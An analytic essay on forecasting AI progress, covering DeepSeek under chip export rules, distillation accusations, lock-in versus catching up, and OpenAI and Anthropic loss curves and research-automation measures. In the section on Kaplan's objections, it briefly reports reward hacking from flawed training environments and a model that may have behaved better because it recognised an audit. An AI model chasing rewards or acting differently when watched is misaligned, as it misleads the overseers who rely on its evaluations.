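The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These restrictions are useful for studying path dependence because they affected one group of developers for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. But the restrictions have never ended, so DeepSeek has never met the condition of having the same inputs as its rivals.

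DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (December 2024) describes how the company worked around the shortage. The training cluster had 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections between chips to meet the first set of rules. Besides using a mixture of experts, V3 saves memory by compressing its intermediate record of earlier text. Most multiplications use 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The engineers also scheduled the work so that the chips computed while data was travelling over the slow connections. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final run, not research or failed experiments.

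Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Grok 4 took about 150 times as much. At nine ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, Grok 4 should have been nearly 20 points ahead. In July 2025 it was about 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's best model, which was built on V3. The nine-point figure comes from Llama models without reasoning training and may be too high for a run like Grok 4's. Even so, DeepSeek somehow made up much of its compute disadvantage.

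Better engineering is one possible explanation. Second Thoughts says the claim that Chinese developers are uniquely efficient is exaggerated, because American developers have also been cutting the cost of a given capability by a factor of about ten each year. American developers publish much less about how they do this, so DeepSeek's methods are better documented but not necessarily better.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another. DeepSeek tested this directly in its 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, using two copies of a small model from Alibaba (32 billion parameters). The copy trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, as R1 had been, solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The copy trained on R1's outputs solved 73%.

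Whether DeepSeek used American models as teachers is disputed. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had. In the review exchange published with the R1 paper in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged that its web training data contained text written by other models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and millions to each of the others. DeepSeek's own distillation set for its smaller models had about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 exchanges are enough to teach a model particular skills but hardly enough to account for DeepSeek's whole position.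 The accusers all compete with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check their logs.

DeepSeek's gap to the frontier was about 5.5 points in both July 2024 and July 2025, and 8.1 points a year later. The model above produces a gap like this for a developer that has fewer chips and learns from the leaders. An equally efficient developer with an eighth of the compute would also be about 8 points behind. DeepSeek's gaps therefore fit a difference in inputs quite well, and they give no reason to think that its past has a separate effect.

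### Are the Chinese developers catching up?

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the measure. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended a trend in the Artificial Analysis index and found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. He did not believe this result, so he repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks and found that the open-weight models' average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout. In late October the best open-weight developer, Moonshot, was 3 points behind on the old version of the index and 12 behind on v5. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was 26 behind.

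Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) warn against measuring all of this history with one set of benchmarks, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era. They think that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the attention it got, but that the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue.

The larger gap on v5 suggests that Chinese developers tune for public tests or distil the skills those tests measure. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code. Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, although it is 18 points ahead overall (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). DeepSeek can't have tuned for questions it had never seen, so at least some of its model's coding skill is real.

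Chinese developers now face a second shock. The export rules had still let them rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. But a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it can no longer rent these chips at all.

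If a developer releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average is six months. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so switching from six-monthly to yearly releases widens the developer's average gap to the frontier by 3.5 points, and the gap just before each release by 7 points. This assumes that each new model is as close to the frontier on its release date as before, which is optimistic for a developer with less compute.

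The rule could also help to answer the general question. If Chinese developers' gaps grow from 2027 while those of other followers such as Meta and Mistral do not, chips are the likely reason. The comparison won't be clean, because American developers are also trying to stop distillation. A wider gap would show only the effect of present inputs. It would be evidence for path dependence only if it remained after the restrictions ended.

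### Lock-in against catching up

David's three ingredients have counterparts in AI development. Training code, chips and model design have to fit together. Researchers can't easily apply their experience with one design to another. And a leader's revenue pays for the compute behind its next model. Second Thoughts describes the third at OpenAI and Anthropic, where early success attracted money, customers and talented staff, which brought more success.

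Software and model design have turned out to lock developers in less than the story of the QWERTY keyboard suggests. Meta replaced both and had a competitive model within about a year. Staff take what they know with them when they change employers, which can help any developer that is recruiting, whether it is ahead or behind. xAI gained from this when it started and lost from it later, and Meta recovered partly by hiring from the leading developers.

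Methods also spread through papers. Meta adopted a design that DeepSeek and others had already shown to work, and DeepSeek still publishes. The leading American developers have mostly stopped publishing, which slows the spread of methods to everyone behind them. Distillation doesn't depend on anyone publishing. Because it copies an existing model, it can keep a follower within a few months of the leader but can't easily put it ahead. Second Thoughts infers that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Chinese progress might slow too.

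Data could also favour the leaders, since millions of people use their coding agents every day and show them where the models fail. None of the three histories can be used to measure the size of any such advantage.

Revenue is the most likely source of lock-in, but it affects the three developers differently. Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, so a bad model did not cut off its compute. DeepSeek lacks comparable income, and its access to chips is restricted. xAI's capacity ended up with a competitor. The revenue loop has also only recently reached its present size, because the leaders' revenue grew mainly in 2026. Most of what happened to Meta and xAI came before that growth, and before AI assistance could have given the leaders much of an advantage. Catching up may therefore have been easier in 2025 than it will be in 2027.

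On balance, these histories suggest that developers with plenty of money can catch up. Meta fell from near the frontier and came most of the way back, and xAI started from nothing and got near the frontier in two years. The main evidence for lock-in is that OpenAI and Anthropic have been at the top together since mid-2026, with five others well behind, but that pattern is too recent to count as persistent.

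This evidence is weak, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer that has fallen well behind has a 20% chance of closing much of the gap within a year under lock-in, and a 60% chance under catching up. Meta's recovery is then three times as likely under catching up as under lock-in. Mistral fell behind at about the same time and did not recover. That outcome is twice as likely under lock-in (80% against 40%), so the combined ratio in favour of catching up drops to 1.5. Counting xAI as a second failure lowers the ratio to 0.75, so the evidence then leans slightly towards lock-in.

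Both additions are open to objection, since Mistral never had Meta's money and xAI has had little time to recover. But without them the only case is Meta, which recovered after changing its staff, leadership, software and data centres within fourteen months. A forecaster cannot tell from Meta's case which of those changes xAI would need to recover.

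## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure about their own models

Outsiders have to reconstruct the histories of Meta, xAI and DeepSeek from their released models. A developer's own researchers also see small test runs, unreleased models and records of how the work is done. If a single developer's progress is predictable, these data should allow better predictions than a trend fitted to all developers' releases. Developers published little of this data before 2026, but the best-known early example was a clear success.

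### Forecasting GPT-4 from much smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. For the first, researchers trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They fitted the final losses with a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The exponent b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from the run, and it was very accurate. This was a demanding test because small errors in the fit grow when it is extrapolated so far. If c were zero and b were −0.05, as in early fits to language models, loss would fall by 37% when compute increased 10,000-fold. An error of just 0.005 in b would then put the forecast off by about 5%.

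The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Here the researchers used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the relation

−average log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the pass rate approaches 100%. Pass rates near zero are very hard to estimate, and OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

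Other abilities did not follow a curve. The Hindsight Neglect task asks a model to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of whether it won. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) had already described this mixture of predictable loss and unpredictable skills, comparing loss to seasonal averages and single skills to the daily weather. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

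OpenAI's forecast was conditional on a given training method and amount of compute, so it could not have predicted when GPT-5 would arrive or what a new training method would add. Outsiders couldn't reuse the forecast either, because the published charts rescale compute so that GPT-4 equals 1.

Predicting the result of GPT-4's pretraining came close to predicting the finished model, because GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning. Later forecasts did not have this advantage.

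### The loss curves of late 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The losses are log-perplexities on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

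OpenAI's loss curve is nearly flat for years and then drops. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss although they came out nearly three years apart. The steady improvement starts with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

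Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his own company's curve (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The table gives some of the values that 机器之心 took from his charts, including those for three models that Anthropic has not released.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
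| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
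| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among released models, loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and has fallen by 0.022 a year since April. The rate from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model is 0.043 a year, about twice as high, but it isn't comparable because it runs from a release date to a date inside the company, and a model usually exists for a while before anyone outside can use it.

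Loss does fall faster across the three unreleased models, by 0.013 in three months, but that is only three data points. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The break in OpenAI's trend doesn't depend on unreleased models, because Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit.

Over the same period, changes in each developer's capability trend did not match changes in its loss trend. OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast, but its best ECI score has risen only slightly faster, if at all. Anthropic's score began rising faster in late 2025, by a factor of 1.9 on METR's main estimate, but its loss curve shows no comparable change at that time.

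Similar AECI gains from single upgrades also came with different drops in loss. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 AECI points over Fable 5 while its loss fell by 0.002. Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points while its loss fell by 0.011.

### Why the two curves can't go on one chart

Anthropic's 0.225 is far below OpenAI's 0.732, but the gap is not evidence that either model is better. The developers measured loss on different texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others.

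The developers also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, whose negative logarithm is 90. If one developer's tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 150, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, makes this objection about Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this part of the problem.

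The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in Don't Worry About the Vase, worries that the curve may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the same code, each token is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress between those two models. That change can't explain a drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having a small amount of test text.

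Training data are harder to correct for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of data and methods from different years between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. They found that better data had raised compute efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold. The runs were tiny, at most 10^19 FLOP, so the split may be different at the frontier. Still, if data are a large part of progress, OpenAI's measure has a weakness, because putting more code into the training mix should lower the loss on OpenAI's code even if the model improves at nothing else. Nothing published shows whether that happened in 2026.

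Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would also make it more useful for forecasting. The drop in the current chart could come from better methods, much more compute, or both, and how long it can continue depends on the cause.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Pachocki published the curve to argue for "common limits" among developers, not to help forecasters. The limits would be based partly on loss, and developers would stop at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He argues that loss captures general ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and can give warning of skills that nobody is testing for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts. He expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't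 know what they will be.

That is a loose forecast, and its date depends almost entirely on the trend break. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the new pace of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would enter that window in early 2027 and leave it by the spring. At the old pace, it would enter in 2028.

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has three objections to using it as a limit.

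The first is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. This follows from the order of the work. Developers measure the loss of the base model, and only afterwards train it to solve problems, so two finished models built on equally good base models have the same loss whatever happened next. His evidence includes OpenAI's own models, whose AECI scores he set beside Pachocki's losses:

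| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights GPT-4o and o3, which are 22 points apart with practically the same loss. A limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. Similarly, the loss of Anthropic's Sonnet models did not change between June 2024 and February 2025, while their AECI rose by 10.5 points, or about 16 a year. This was roughly Anthropic's normal pace at the time, so all of its visible progress in those eight months came from something other than lower pretraining loss. This is also weak evidence against nostalgebraist's idea that Anthropic had largely missed the gains from reasoning training until late 2025.

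The table also allows a rough conversion of loss into points. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both non-reasoning models, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. The score rose by 27, including whatever further reinforcement learning added. One pair of models is weak evidence for a conversion rate, but a forecaster at OpenAI who knew only the loss of each base model would have predicted far too little progress up to 2025 and then quite possibly too much.

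Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to manipulate or neglect once a limit depends on it. By 机器之心's account, he lists several ways to make a model's loss look worse without hurting the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the test text drift away from the format the model knows. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by doing this. To make an ECI score look worse, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. Developers probably report their loss curves honestly now, but the curves would become less useful for forecasting if regulators adopted them.

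Third, a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. He gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through this later training together. Larger models had lower scores, which are better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better during the test.

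### A steady score on top of a bent curve

It is still odd that OpenAI's loss could change pace so sharply without affecting its capability scores. METR staff proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that had less review than METR's usual reports. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how much they gain from using many output tokens to work through a problem before answering. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model hardly changes. At OpenAI, the balance between improving the base model and improving the use of output tokens has varied over time, and neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index limits how many tokens a model can use.

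Suppose, as an invented example, that better use of tokens added 12 points to the score in 2025 and better pretraining added 2, and that in 2026 they added 4 and 12. The yearly gain from pretraining would have grown sixfold, but the total gain would have risen only from 14 points to 16.

This would repeat the group-curve problem inside one company, with a smooth total made of parts that progress unevenly. The total stays smooth only if one source of progress picks up about when the other fades. Limited resources may explain this timing, since a developer will tend to move its chips and staff to whatever is producing gains, even if nobody is planning for a smooth total. gw's suggestion that OpenAI neglected pretraining for two years and then caught up fits this explanation quite well. If the explanation is right, the total is easier to forecast than either part, and internal loss data would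 help mainly by showing how much each part can still improve.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

With Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, Google DeepMind reported on an internal capability index, but it has not published a loss curve. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, and Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

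Google DeepMind's progress had not looked steady from outside. Its best public ECI score rose less than half as much in the year to July 2026 as in the year before, although the cutoff dates account for some of the difference. An internal index can include models on the day they are finished, so release timing does not affect it. It may also give weight to different skills than the ECI does.

Only an insider could have used the explanation for Argon in advance. Anyone who knew that Google DeepMind was putting unusual amounts of compute into its next model had a reason to forecast a score above the line, but outsiders didn't find out until the score was released.

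In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the developer's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This need not contradict the October report. AI could supply a growing share of each gain while the gains stay the same size, if new ideas are also getting harder to find. Releases could also become more frequent without adding more points per year. It is also possible that the pace of progress changed between the two statements. Because the October statement rests on an index and the November one on a manager's impression, it seems reasonable to keep the steady slope as the central forecast for Google DeepMind, but to take a faster one more seriously than before.

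### What OpenAI found about its own research

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic or Google DeepMind about how its research gets done. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warned in the report that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as its measures of activity. A second OpenAI report with the same main title, published on 18 November 2026, grouped the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs. They include spending on agents, lines of code, experiments and an OpenAI version of the ECI.

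The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight. It also reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, and that the median researcher's daily usage would cost $2,400 at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

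In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding on inference systems. In interviews, researchers complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop". They said that humans had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

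Measures closer to the finished model changed less. Agent runtime rose elevenfold. Success on the shorter tasks doubled, but the mix of tasks changed, so some of that gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. According to Grendel1209's reading of OpenAI's figures, experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, and the ECI shows at most a mild acceleration. A forecast of research progress based on agent runtime would therefore be very different from one based on the ECI. Delay may explain part of the difference, because research done with October's agents goes into models that come out in 2027.

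Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

### Naam's gap between benchmarks and work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts success rates at OpenAI and Google into time horizons like METR's, at 80% success, and compares them with the horizons implied by their models' ECI scores. The ECI-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The best model from any developer at the start of September had an ECI-implied horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives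 horizons for real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam blames the benchmarks, which consist of tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while most real work is messier. He adds that the gap between OpenAI's internal horizon and the extrapolations is growing, because the internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of a developer's ECI score could mislead about what its AI does for its own researchers.

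The best reply is that the 80% threshold is sensitive to failures that have little to do with task length. Some delegated tasks fail because the data are missing, the idea was wrong, or the researcher asked for something impossible. Naam's addendum lists impossible tasks among the objections he received. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no AI can succeed on more than 80% of them, and the 80% horizon is close to zero however capable the model.

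A rough calculation with OpenAI's two groups of tasks shows how much this matters. It uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the groups' midpoints on a logarithmic scale) and assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount with each doubling of length.

| | March | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

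The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so the method seems close to his. The 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months, as he says. The 50% horizon grew about as fast as expected from the ECI. At 14 ECI points a year and five points per doubling, it would grow 3.1-fold in seven months. The 80% figures also lie far below the shortest tasks in the data, so they depend much more on the assumed straight line than the 50% figures do.

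Excluding impossible tasks narrows the gap in level but doesn't close it. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 33 minutes in October, and Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 16. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would be 77 minutes and the ratio about 7. So Naam is right about the level, in that benchmark horizons overstate, probably by a lot, how long a task a researcher can hand over and expect to get back done. His claim about the slope is much weaker, and the slope matters more for forecasting next year's progress.

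Two other objections on Naam's list are that the ECI may be the wrong measure to start from and that Anthropic may be far ahead. The second is hard to test because Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, which Naam also complains about.

### A lead of about three months

The clearest benefit of internal data is an early look at models that exist but haven't been released. Anthropic's unreleased November model scores 6.9 AECI points more than Fable 5.2, which came out the same month. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, that is just under three months of progress. An employee who wants to know how good the next public Claude will be doesn't have to extrapolate, at least for the next few months.

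Insiders also know about company decisions that trend lines don't include. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If all progress stopped for that long, Anthropic would lose about three points. The loss will probably be smaller, since reinforcement learning on existing models can continue.

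A developer's internal data gives it much less of an advantage in forecasting a year ahead. OpenAI's researchers had their own loss curve in early 2026, but the public trend line through reasoning models, most of them OpenAI's, still predicted GPT-6 Astra's score to within a fraction of a point. Kaplan argues that methods have improved so quickly that a model's total training compute has become a poor guide to its ability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run. The compute of the next run, the internal figure that earlier forecasters wanted most, may therefore be less useful than it was in 2023.

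Outsiders mostly have to take the new numbers on trust. Readers of *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) disagreed about whether the 186.3 was a surprise. One commenter found it about on trend, since the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have led to 185 by mid-November. Another called the rise since September extremely dramatic, and noticed that an Anthropic system card had given Mythos 5.2 only 177.1, which is 2.3 points less than Kaplan gives its sibling Fable 5.2. Anthropic may have changed the weights in its index, which could account for a third of the gap that readers were interpreting. The comparison with OpenAI is also uneven, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in their public versions.

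Outsiders cannot rerun the loss measurements because the test texts are private. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as employees and could test unreleased models. METR did an early version of this during eleven weeks at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.
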